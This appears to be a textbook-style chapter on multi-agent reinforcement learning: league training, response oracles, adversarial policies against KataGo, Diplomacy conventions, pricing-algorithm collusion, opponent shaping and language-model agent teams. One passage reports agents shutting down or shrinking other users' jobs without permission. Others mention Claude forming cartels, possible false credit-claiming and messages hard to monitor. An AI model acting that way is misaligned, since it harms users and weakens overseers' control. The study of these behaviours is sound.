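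An agent can avoid forgetting by playing all its past versions equally often, as in fictitious play, but it then wastes many games on opponents it nearly always beats. AlphaStar instead chose harder opponents more often. If w is the learner's chance of beating past opponent B, the probability of choosing B is proportional to

$$(1-w)^p$$

where p controls how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. Suppose p = 1 and the learner beats three past opponents 99%, 70% and 30% of the time. It then plays them in about 1%, 30% and 69% of its games.

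The full method, called league training, adds agents whose only purpose is to find weaknesses. It works as follows.

1. Every agent starts as a network that has learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games.
2. Three main agents, one for each race, learn to beat everyone. They play 35% of their games against the current main agents and 50% against past players of all kinds, with harder ones more likely. The other 15% are against past main agents they can no longer beat and past exploiters.
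3. Three main exploiters train only against the main agents. When one of them beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the league saves a frozen copy of it. The exploiter then goes back to the human-imitating network and starts again.
4. Six league exploiters look for strategies that beat every saved player. The league saves copies of them under a similar rule, and each time there is a 25% chance that the exploiter starts again.
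5. The frozen copies become opponents for the main agents, which then have to learn to beat them.

An exploiter only needs to find a weakness, not play well in general, and restarting it makes it more likely to find a different weakness next time. In the simplified game, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824.

The 12 agents trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 saved players. AlphaStar then played anonymously online and placed above 99.8% of ranked human players with each of the three races. To check for cycling, Vinyals and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium among all the saved players at each point in training. The equilibrium gave little weight to old players, so the newest strategies were mostly better than the earlier ones. This is good evidence against cycling within the league, but the test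 can't reveal weaknesses that no saved player had found.

AlphaStar's success depended on human data as well as the league. Without human data, an agent in the simplified game reached a rating of 149, far below the 603 of the game's built-in "Elite" program. Throughout training, AlphaStar's agents also received a penalty for moving away from the policy that imitated humans, much as regularised methods pull policies towards a reference.

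The online games were also a limited test. Opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar, and the final version played 30 games with each race. Vinyals and colleagues point out that these games don't directly measure whether people could exploit AlphaStar by playing against it repeatedly.

League training is hard to reproduce with fewer resources. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt in which each exploiter needed more than ten days to train for as many steps as AlphaStar's exploiters did. With shorter training, the exploiters were too weak to keep up with the main agent and fell further behind over time.

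### Policy-space response oracles

AlphaStar's league is related to a more general method, which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call policy-space response oracles. An oracle here is a procedure that finds a best response. The method treats whole policies as if they were single moves in a small game:

1. Give each player a set containing one policy, such as acting at random.
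2. Play every combination of policies and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Use the table to decide how often each player should use each of its policies, for example by finding a Nash equilibrium of the small game.
4. For each player, freeze the others' mixtures and train a new policy to beat them.
5. Add the new policies to the sets and return to step 2.

Because the opponents stay fixed during step 4, any single-agent method can train the new policy.

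Rock-paper-scissors shows why the mixture matters. Suppose both players start with rock. The best response is paper, which is also the best choice in the small game of rock and paper. The best response to paper is scissors. The small game now contains all three actions, and its equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No new policy can beat that mixture, so the process stops. A learner that responds only to the latest policy would go back to rock and repeat the cycle forever.

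Several familiar methods are special cases that differ only in step 3. Putting all the weight on the latest policy gives repeated best responses, which is close to self-play. Equal weights on all past policies give fictitious play.

If step 3 computes an exact equilibrium and step 4 finds exact best responses, the method finds an equilibrium of any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many policies, although it may have to add every policy first. In practice, step 4 uses reinforcement learning, which can miss a better response, so a run may stop finding improvements before it reaches an equilibrium.

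More players cause further problems. The table needs an entry for every combination of policies, so with 20 policies per player, it has 400 entries for two players and 1.28 billion for seven. Step 3 also becomes much harder to compute, and Lanctot and colleagues warn that the new policies can overfit to one particular equilibrium. Researchers are still developing the method. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) keeps to two-player zero-sum games, where the guarantees are strongest, while *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to generate policies that people can read.

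### Spinning tops

Strategic cycles are less of a problem for training if they mostly involve weak strategies. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that this is the case in games people enjoy playing. They picture a game's strategies arranged in the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. The shape is wide in the middle and narrow at both ends, because there are few ways to play extremely well and few ways to lose to everybody.

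"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that strategies at middle levels of skill can form enormous cycles. Suppose two programs can use their early moves to signal a number to each other while either could still win. Each program can then look up in a prearranged table whether to win or lose against that opponent. If each can signal n bits, there can be 2ⁿ such programs, and the table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one long cycle. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. No sensible player would use these strategies, so the proof does not show how often cycles disrupt training.

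Czarnecki and colleagues found the spinning-top shape in samples of strategies from nine games. *JiangJun* (2023) found it in more than 10,000 online Chinese chess matches between people, where cycles were strongest among players with mid-range ratings.

The spinning top also helps explain why training against many opponents is useful. In a simplified model, strategies form layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. If a layer consists of rock, paper and scissors, an agent that trains only against rock may learn paper, which is no improvement in skill. An agent that has to beat all three must find a strategy from a higher layer. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that this kind of training converges if the pool of opponents is at least as large as the lowest layer the pool occupies.

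Go is a clear counterexample to this model, under which a superhuman program should rarely lose to a weak one.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by self-play and is far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze its weights and trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat it. This is a way to estimate exploitability, which for a policy π in a two-player zero-sum game is

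$$E(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - v$$

Here u(π′, π) is the average payoff of an opponent π′ against π, and v is the payoff that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. In Go, the best opponent against π is unknown, but any trained adversary's average payoff is a lower bound on the best opponent's.

The adversary won 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, more than enough for superhuman play. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the players take turns going first, the value of the game, v, is 0. KataGo's exploitability was therefore at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

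Human amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats human amateurs, so this cycle spans nearly the whole range of Go skill. The samples behind the spinning-top picture probably lack such cycles because they contain few strategies designed to beat one particular opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues did note that reinforcement learning can find weak strategies of this kind, and that people had found exploits against OpenAI Five.

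KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. One trained an attacker and a defender in turn over nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The table shows how new or retrained adversaries did against each defence.

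| Defence | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| Positions from the attack, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine-round defence is the most informative about learning dynamics. The final defender beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds, and the final attacker beat all the defenders, so judged by results against past opponents, both sides had improved without cycling. Yet a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move. When the defender examined 4,096 positions, the attacker won only 4%, so the defence did make attacks harder.

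Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because many self-play Go programs share it and changing the network did not remove it. An agent that trains only against opponents with the same weakness gets no training signal to correct it. They suggest that policy-space response oracles or DeepNash might do better, but did not test either.

KataGo became steadily stronger over a long period of self-play training, but this did not bring it close to an equilibrium. Its losses to the adversaries don't show that its training was unstable. The adversaries beat it after training, when its weights were fixed, and it quickly learned to beat any particular adversary that appeared in its training games.

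### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight over a map of Europe. Everyone writes down their orders at the same time, and a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders. Attacks usually need support from another unit, so players have to form temporary alliances to make progress. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to coordinate through their moves alone.

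Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play with no human data. Each turn, a network proposes promising orders for each player, and the program looks for an approximate equilibrium among them. It then searches for orders that would do better against that equilibrium and adds them to the proposals. DORA's networks learn from the resulting choices and expected scores.

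DORA was first tested on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, which uses the same map and rules as the full game. It scored an average of 87% in 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. It was still quite exploitable, as an agent trained specifically to beat it won 90.5% of games.

With seven players, the results depended heavily on who else was playing. Bakhtin and colleagues put one copy of an agent in a game with six copies of another. Equally good agents would each score about 14.3% on average. SearchBot is an earlier program based on human games, and the human-initialised agent started from human games before learning by self-play.

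| One copy of | Against six copies of | Average score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | a second DORA run | 7.5% |
| The second DORA run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-initialised agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-initialised agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | human-initialised agent | 2.2% |

The two DORA runs used the same method but different random seeds, and each did badly among copies of the other. Each run had probably settled on its own conventions, such as which unit attacks and which one supports it. If two players follow different conventions, the attack fails, even though either convention would have worked if both had followed it. A difference in skill can't explain the result, because the better agent should then have scored above 14.3%.

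This can't happen between equilibrium policies in a two-player zero-sum game, because each one secures at least the value of the game against any opponent, including a policy from a different equilibrium. With three or more players, this guarantee no longer holds, even if the game is zero-sum.

For example, suppose three players, A, B and C, each name one of the others at the same time. If two players name each other, they get 1 each and the third gets −2. Otherwise everyone gets 0. In one equilibrium, A and B always name each other. Suppose A then joins, with the same policy, a group where B and C have learned to name each other, which is also an equilibrium. A still names B, but now gets −2 instead of 1.

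Self-play can still work well with more than two players. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that similar methods reached superhuman performance in six-player poker. Diplomacy seems harder because players need partners to make progress, and a partner is only useful if it follows the same convention.

Later work on Diplomacy kept training closer to human play. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), retrained versions of DORA and the human-initialised agent scored 13% and 20% respectively in games with a mixed group of agents. During self-play, the human-initialised agent kept using the original human-based network to propose orders, which limited how far it could drift from human conventions. Human data helped AlphaStar explore, but in Diplomacy it also helps select an equilibrium that other players will recognise.

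### Hide-and-seek and the autocurriculum

Self-play can also lead agents to discover skills that nobody set out to teach them. When one side improves, the other has a new problem to solve, and its solution creates the next problem for the first side. Researchers call this an autocurriculum because the agents generate their own sequence of lessons.

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers, among walls, movable boxes and ramps. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place. At every time step, each hider gets +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. The seekers can't move for the first 40% of the game, so the hiders have time to prepare.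 Neither team gets any reward for using the objects.

The agents went through six phases.

| Phase | New behaviour | Training games played so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to get into the shelters | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders move the ramps far away and lock them | About 110 million |
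| 5 | Seekers ride on top of boxes to reach the shelters | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later |

The researchers expected phase 4 to be the last, but a new strategy appeared about 270 million games later. The simulator let an agent push itself along even when its feet were off the ground, so a seeker could climb a locked ramp, step onto a box, grab it and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. A developer who had stopped watching after 200 million games could reasonably have concluded that the strategies had settled.

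The sequence was unexpected, but Baker and colleagues, who report results from three independent runs, describe it as fairly robust, provided that the layout varied enough during training. With less variation, fewer phases appeared. The batch size, or amount of data in each update, also mattered. Runs with batches of 32,000 or more reached phase 4, while those with batches of 8,000 or 16,000 never did. An early run could help a developer predict a later one with the same settings, but might be a poor guide to a larger run.

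An autocurriculum and a strategic cycle both arise because each side adapts to the other, and it may not be possible to distinguish them by rewards alone. In hide-and-seek, the hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to defend against surfing, probably because small teams often didn't have time to lock every box. The researchers instead tracked how often agents moved and locked each type of object.

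Baker and colleagues also tested whether the skills agents learned in hide-and-seek carried over to other tasks, such as navigation and construction. On several of these tasks, these agents learned faster or performed better in the end than agents starting from scratch. But the differences were modest, and the researchers suspect the skills were too closely tied to the original game to adapt easily.

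## If training does settle, does it settle on an outcome anyone wanted?

Training can settle on an equilibrium that leaves every agent worse off than necessary. This can happen when the agents' interests partly overlap, and the prisoner's dilemma is the simplest case. In a game between two opposed sides, a policy close to equilibrium is at least hard to beat.

With the payoffs from the first section, let q be the probability that the other agent cooperates. Cooperating earns 3q on average, and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q), so the advantage of defecting is

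$$(1 + 4q) - 3q = 1 + q$$

This is always positive, so two agents that each follow their own reward move steadily towards defection, without cycles or chaos, and end up with 1 each instead of 3. If something disturbs them, they go back to defecting. A more efficient learning algorithm would only make them defect sooner.

### Two stable outcomes

A game can also have a good stable outcome and a bad one. In the stag hunt, two hunters earn 4 each if they hunt a stag together. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 3 from hunting hares. If both hunt hares, they get 1 each. When the partner hunts stag with probability q, hunting stag earns an average of 4q and hunting hares earns an average of 1 + 2q, so hunting stag is better only if q is above 1/2.

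The outcome depends on where the hunters start. Under replicator dynamics, they end up hunting stags if their starting probabilities of doing so add up to more than 1, and hares if the sum is less than 1. Hunters who start at 70% and 40% end up with 4 each, while those who start at 70% and 20% end up with 1 each. If the hunters are neural networks, their random initial weights could determine which outcome they reach.

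The good outcome can become much harder to reach in a larger group. Suppose a hare is always worth 2, and a stag is worth 4 to each hunter but only if everyone hunts it. With two hunters, the stag is worth pursuing if the partner joins more than half the time. With ten, each of the other nine has to join about 93% of the time.

### Scarcity and conflict

Cooperating is a single action in these small games, but in most real tasks agents have to learn how to cooperate or defect, and one may be harder to learn than the other. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studied this with two simple video games in which each agent trained its own deep Q-network.

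In the game Gathering, two agents earn 1 point for each apple they collect, and apples grow back after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earns no points, so its only benefit is to leave more apples for the shooter. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often if apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time. If apples were plentiful, they mostly left each other alone.

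The researchers then matched peaceful policies from the plentiful settings against aggressive ones from the scarce settings, and recorded the average scores in payoff tables. Most of the tables that showed a conflict between individual and shared interests were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, but a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one had none.

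In Wolfpack, two agents hunt a third, and both score if they are close together when one of them catches it. Raising the reward for joint captures made the agents hunt together more. Depending on the settings, the payoff tables included prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts.

Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that a larger network helps agents learn the harder skill in each game, which is hitting a moving rival rather than picking apples in Gathering, and hunting together rather than alone in Wolfpack. These networks were tiny, with 32 units in each hidden layer by default, so the result doesn't show how large models will behave. But it is a good reason not to assume that more capable agents will be either more or less cooperative.

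### Algorithms that learn to charge high prices

Cooperation between agents can also be a bad outcome if it harms other people. Firms that compete on price would earn more if they all charged more, but their customers would lose out. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether simple pricing programs learn by themselves to coordinate on higher prices.

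In the main version, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and each uses Q-learning to set its price. The competitive price, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, is about 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximises the firms' joint profit, is about 1.93. Each program chooses among 15 prices that cover slightly more than this range. Its only input is the two prices from the previous period, so it has 3,375 values to learn, one for each price in each of 225 states. The programs choose prices at random at first, then do so less often over time. They can't communicate, and they aren't programmed to cooperate.

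The researchers measured success by the profit gain,

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where π̄ is the average profit per firm after learning settles, πᴺ is the profit at the competitive price and πᴹ is the profit at the monopoly price. A gain of 0 means full competition, and a gain of 1 means that the firms do as well as a monopoly.

Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four. With the learning and exploration rates in the middle of their ranges, learning took an average of 850,000 periods, or about eight years if each period lasted five minutes.

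To find out why neither firm undercut the other, the researchers forced one program to lower its price for a single period after learning had settled. The other program cut its own price in response, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the firm's discounted profits, typically by 3–4%. When the programs gave little weight to future profits, so that the threat of a price war mattered less, the profit gain fell as low as 16%. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to collude, by which they mean keeping prices high through rewards and punishments.

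### Punishment or incomplete learning?

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because programs may also charge too much if they haven't discovered that undercutting is profitable. Economists call this spurious collusion. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accept that it can happen, even in markets where real collusion is impossible by design. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms can get locked into high prices in this way.

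How much a program learns from each period matters. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the value of the price it charged. den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, cite work by John Asker and colleagues in which programs learned to compete when they also estimated what other prices would have earned. But Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, argued that Asker's programs explored mechanically, and that programs that explore at random do learn real collusion.

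Den Boer and colleagues also objected to the test with the forced price cut, showing that non-collusive strategies can produce the same price war and recovery. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) followed this up in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the original market, froze their policies and ran several further tests. In the last row of the table, a price index of 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

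| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one program to cut its price | The rival cuts its price in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs |
| Force one program to raise its price to the monopoly level | The rival cuts its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs |
| Replace the partner with one that cooperates until undercut, then punishes forever | 77% of programs undercut it within four periods |
| Calculate the best possible response to the partner | It earns 17.5% more on average than the learned policy |
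| Pair programs from different training runs | The price index falls from 0.67 to 0.13 |

The recovery after a price war is weak evidence of a deliberate scheme. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, all 225 possible states eventually lead back to the same long-run prices, so prices would recover after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found nearly the same thing in 92% of their sessions, but took it as a sign that the programs restart cooperation after a punishment.

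The fourth test is the most damaging to the idea of punishment. A single price cut still lost money in 92% of pairs, so the rival's reaction does deter that move. But a firm that planned ahead and kept adjusting its price could have earned considerably more. The original study put the average loss from not responding optimally at only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this figure covers only single departures from the usual prices. They also trained five pairs until their policies stopped changing, as in the original study, and the available gain was still 10.4%.

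The newer evidence suggests that prices in this market stay high mainly because the programs stop exploring before they find a better response. But Q-learning can learn to punish. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), the program learned to cooperate with a cooperative rival and to punish a deviation for one period, which made collusion worthwhile for its competitors.

Customers pay the same high price in either case, but the explanation affects how long that price is likely to last. If incomplete learning keeps prices up, one firm with a better algorithm could bring them down. Changing partners also lowers prices, though perhaps only briefly. When Calvano and colleagues rematched programs that were still learning, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. The two DORA runs in Diplomacy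 had a similar problem with unfamiliar partners.

It is unclear how much of this applies to real markets. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the price index fell from 0.64 to 0.23 when they allowed 200 possible prices instead of 15 and kept the amount of training the same. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites evidence of collusion among German petrol stations after pricing algorithms became widely available in 2017, but that can't show that the algorithms learned to collude in the same way. A firm could also choose a program designed to collude. *Learning to collude in a pricing duopoly* proves that one such algorithm reaches the prices that maximise joint revenue if both firms use it and both benefit from those prices. Language models may not need any training in a market to collude, because Claude formed cartels in a business simulation described in the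 next section.

### Shaping how an opponent learns

An agent can try to escape a bad equilibrium through opponent shaping, which means accounting for how its own behaviour affects what others learn. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea with an algorithm called LOLA.

An ordinary learner improves its return against the opponent's current policy. A LOLA agent improves the return it expects after the opponent's next learning step. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' weights and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns, it tries to increase

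$$V_1(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$$

where η is the opponent's assumed step size. For small steps, the LOLA agent moves its weights in the direction

$$\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 \;+\; \eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$$

The first term is ordinary learning. The second combines how much the agent would gain from a change in the opponent's policy with how much its own policy can cause that change.

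In matching pennies, LOLA's update is identical to the extragradient step that turned the outward spiral inward, provided all the step sizes are equal. In a repeated version of the game, LOLA agents with exact gradients played the equilibrium about 99% of the time, while ordinary learners never did.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, shaping makes things worse. The opponent's gain from defecting is 1 + q, where q is now the LOLA agent's probability of cooperating, so cooperating more makes defection more attractive to the opponent. Shaping helps when the game repeats and agents can respond to the previous round, because an agent can then reward its opponent for cooperating. Two LOLA agents usually learned tit-for-tat, in which each agent cooperates first and then copies the other's last move.

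The table gives the average returns per round in Foerster and colleagues' repeated game, where each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. An agent that defects alone gets 0, and its partner gets −3.

| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA agent and ordinary learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.04 | −1.04 |

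LOLA also worked with neural networks in a small coin-collecting game, where an agent loses points when the other takes its coins. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own, while ordinary learners took coins regardless of whose they were. But these LOLA agents had access to each other's weights, and when they had to estimate each other's policies from behaviour instead, the share fell to about 60%.

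An agent can also use the same ability to extort the other learner, because the formula contains only the agent's own return. The middle row of the table already shows an uneven split. The ordinary learner does better than it would against another ordinary learner, but the LOLA agent takes about 60% of the joint gain over mutual defection.

A determined extortionist could take much more. The physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson described suitable strategies in 2012. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, suppose an agent cooperates with these probabilities:

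- 11/13 after both agents cooperated;
- 1/2 after it cooperated and the opponent defected;
- 7/26 after it defected and the opponent cooperated;
- 0 after both defected.

In the long run, the opponent does best by cooperating every time, which earns it 1.91 per round while the extortionist earns 3.73. An opponent that learns only from its own reward would have reason to accept this, since mutual defection would earn it only 1 per round. Foerster and colleagues' agents didn't exploit their opponents to this extent, but their results show that a shaper can benefit from a learner that doesn't anticipate it.

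LOLA also assumes that its opponent is an ordinary learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to influence the other without adapting in return. LOLA agents can move away from a stable equilibrium that ordinary learners would stay at. Later methods correct some of these problems. *LOQA* (2024) describes one of them, stable opponent shaping, as having strong convergence guarantees.

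### Separate agents for separate users

Agents can also produce poor group outcomes when nobody has trained them together. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave language models tasks in which several users' requests compete for a shared resource. It compared one agent serving all the users with a team of agents that each served one user and could message each other. The models' weights were fixed, so the experiments concern how the agents interact.

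There were four settings:

- researchers sharing a budget for AI use;
- programmers trying to get their code merged before a deadline;
- urgent patients seeking appointments at a fully booked clinic;
- friends placing a group order or booking a trip together.

The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in the first three. The budget and merging scores are percentages of the best achievable value. The clinic score is the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked the displaced patient.

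| Setting | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code merging | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent followed it about twice as often as a team of agents did.

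In the budget setting, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents shut down or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a good group score can hide behaviour that individual users would object to.

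Not all of these failures are social dilemmas. In the group orders, an agent often checked out before it had read the message containing the request. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, while rerunning them without that change fixed 46%. In the clinic, agents often offered alternatives or later dates instead of moving a routine appointment. Clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's score from 71% to 95%, well above the single agent's 84%. In the budget setting, a team leader told to put the most valuable jobs first also helped. Separate agents therefore do not always do worse, but these remedies require somebody with authority over the whole system. Without one, agents with incompatible goals can end up in a turf war, as in Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, which a later section covers.

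Agents can also fail because they are too similar. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gave groups of nine agents the same information and counted how many of eight possible jobs they completed. Giving each agent a different number raised the average from 6.0 to 7.25 for the model Sol and from 5.0 to 7.25 for Gemini. Giving all nine the same number did not have this effect. The overall share of agents choosing each option was almost the same in both conditions, but different numbers spread the choices more evenly across the groups. Another model, Haiku, made the same choice whatever number it received.

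## What happens when language models are trained together?

The language models in those last experiments had fixed weights. When a developer trains several models in one environment, the weights change too. How much trouble this causes depends mainly on which models learn and how the developer divides the reward.

A language model's observations and actions are both text. One set of weights can fill several roles because the developer can prompt each copy differently, for example by instructing one to solve a problem and another to check the solution.

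### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who learns | Weights | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator and subagents | The orchestrator alone, or everyone | Shared or separate | Usually one reward for the final result |
| Peers on one task | Everyone | Shared or separate | One reward for the group, or credit for each agent's contribution |
| Proposer and solver | Both, at once or in turn | One model with two prompts, or two models | More for the proposer if the task is hard, more for the solver if the answer is good |
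| Competitors | One agent or all | Copies of one model, or different models | Each agent's own score |

Moonshot AI trains its Kimi model with PARL (parallel-agent reinforcement learning), which updates only the orchestrator and keeps the subagents frozen. This keeps the orchestrator's environment fixed, so the training is ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning, but the subagents can't improve. WideSeek-R1, a system for broad web searches, instead trains the orchestrator and subagents together as copies of one model.

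OpenAI has trained models as peers that can message each other and work towards shared objectives. Noam Brown called this "a very difficult thing to train", Understanding AI reports. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work. Brown attributed the later success mainly to the models becoming more general and powerful. The difficulty he described came from single-agent training habits, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI's runs cycled or became chaotic.

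Rewarding peers for their individual contributions can bring conflict into a cooperative task. If the total credit is fixed, one agent can gain credit only if another loses it. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents could learn to claim credit falsely, or to obscure their work so that others can't take credit for it. Anderson adds that even when agents cooperate fully, limits on how much they can write may push them towards terse messages that people find hard to monitor. Both are predictions rather than experimental results.

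Most published systems that train language models as competitors are small. SPIRAL and MARSHAL both use self-play between two agents, and SPIRAL's games are zero-sum. The skills models learn this way seem to carry over to other tasks. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that SPIRAL raised a four-billion-weight model's average score on seven maths tests from 42.6% to 47.0%.

### When is it still a game?

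Game-theoretic instability requires the agents' rewards to differ. Let Vₖ be agent k's expected return, which depends on the weights θ₁, …, θ_K of all K agents. If all the agents share one set of weights θ, the training program adds their policy gradients together:

$$g(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial V_k}{\partial \theta_k}(\theta, \dots, \theta)$$

When every agent has the same return V, this sum is the gradient of V(θ, …, θ), by the chain rule. If training follows the exact gradient in small enough steps, it climbs a single function and can't cycle, just as when agents with separate weights share one return.

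Sharing weights isn't enough by itself. A network that plays both sides of rock-paper-scissors can still cycle through the three actions.

A developer can also turn a common-reward game into a mixed-motive one by accident. Suppose each agent receives a reward of 1 when the group succeeds but loses a small amount for every page it writes itself. Each agent would then prefer the others to do the writing, and the group may write too little.

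The theory of cycles and chaos is therefore most relevant to competitors, to proposers and solvers, and to peers that are rewarded individually. It mostly doesn't apply to models that share one reward, or to an orchestrator whose subagents are frozen. Training those systems can still run into noisy gradients, overly large steps and local optima, as training a single network can.

### When one agent's updates are too large

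Training can become unstable even when all the agents share the same objective. In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) traced one such problem to how a popular training method scales rewards.

The method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), runs the same task N times and compares the results. If run i earns reward Rⁱ, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards over all N runs, the run's advantage is

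$$A^i = \frac{R^i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training raises the probability of everything written in runs with a positive advantage and lowers it for runs with a negative advantage. With several agents, every output in a run gets the same advantage, whichever agent wrote it.

Over the N runs, the squared advantage averages exactly 1, which keeps the updates at a standard size. But some agents act more often in some runs than in others. Let μₖ and σₖ be the mean and standard deviation of the reward over agent k's own outputs, so that a run counts once for every time the agent acted in it. The average of (R − μ)² over those outputs is their variance plus the squared distance between the two means. Agent k's squared advantage therefore averages

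$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Suppose a group of agents attempts a question ten times and succeeds in nine of them. A success earns 1 and a failure 0, so μ = 0.9 and σ = 0.3. The search agent acts once in one of the successful runs and nine times in the failed one, where the group kept looking for an answer it never found. For this agent, μₖ = 0.1 and σₖ = 0.3, and the formula gives

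$$\frac{0.09 + 0.64}{0.09} \approx 8.1$$

The search agent's squared advantages are about eight times as large as normal. Its gradients are typically nearly three times as long as normal, if we ignore a correction that Feng and colleagues found to be small in practice.

The remedy is to use each agent's own mean and standard deviation, so that its advantage is (Rⁱ − μₖ)/σₖ. The table shows the effect in the example.

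| | Scaled over all runs | Scaled over the search agent's own outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine outputs in the failed run | −3 | −0.33 |
| The output in the successful run | +0.33 | +3 |
| Average advantage | −2.67 | 0 |
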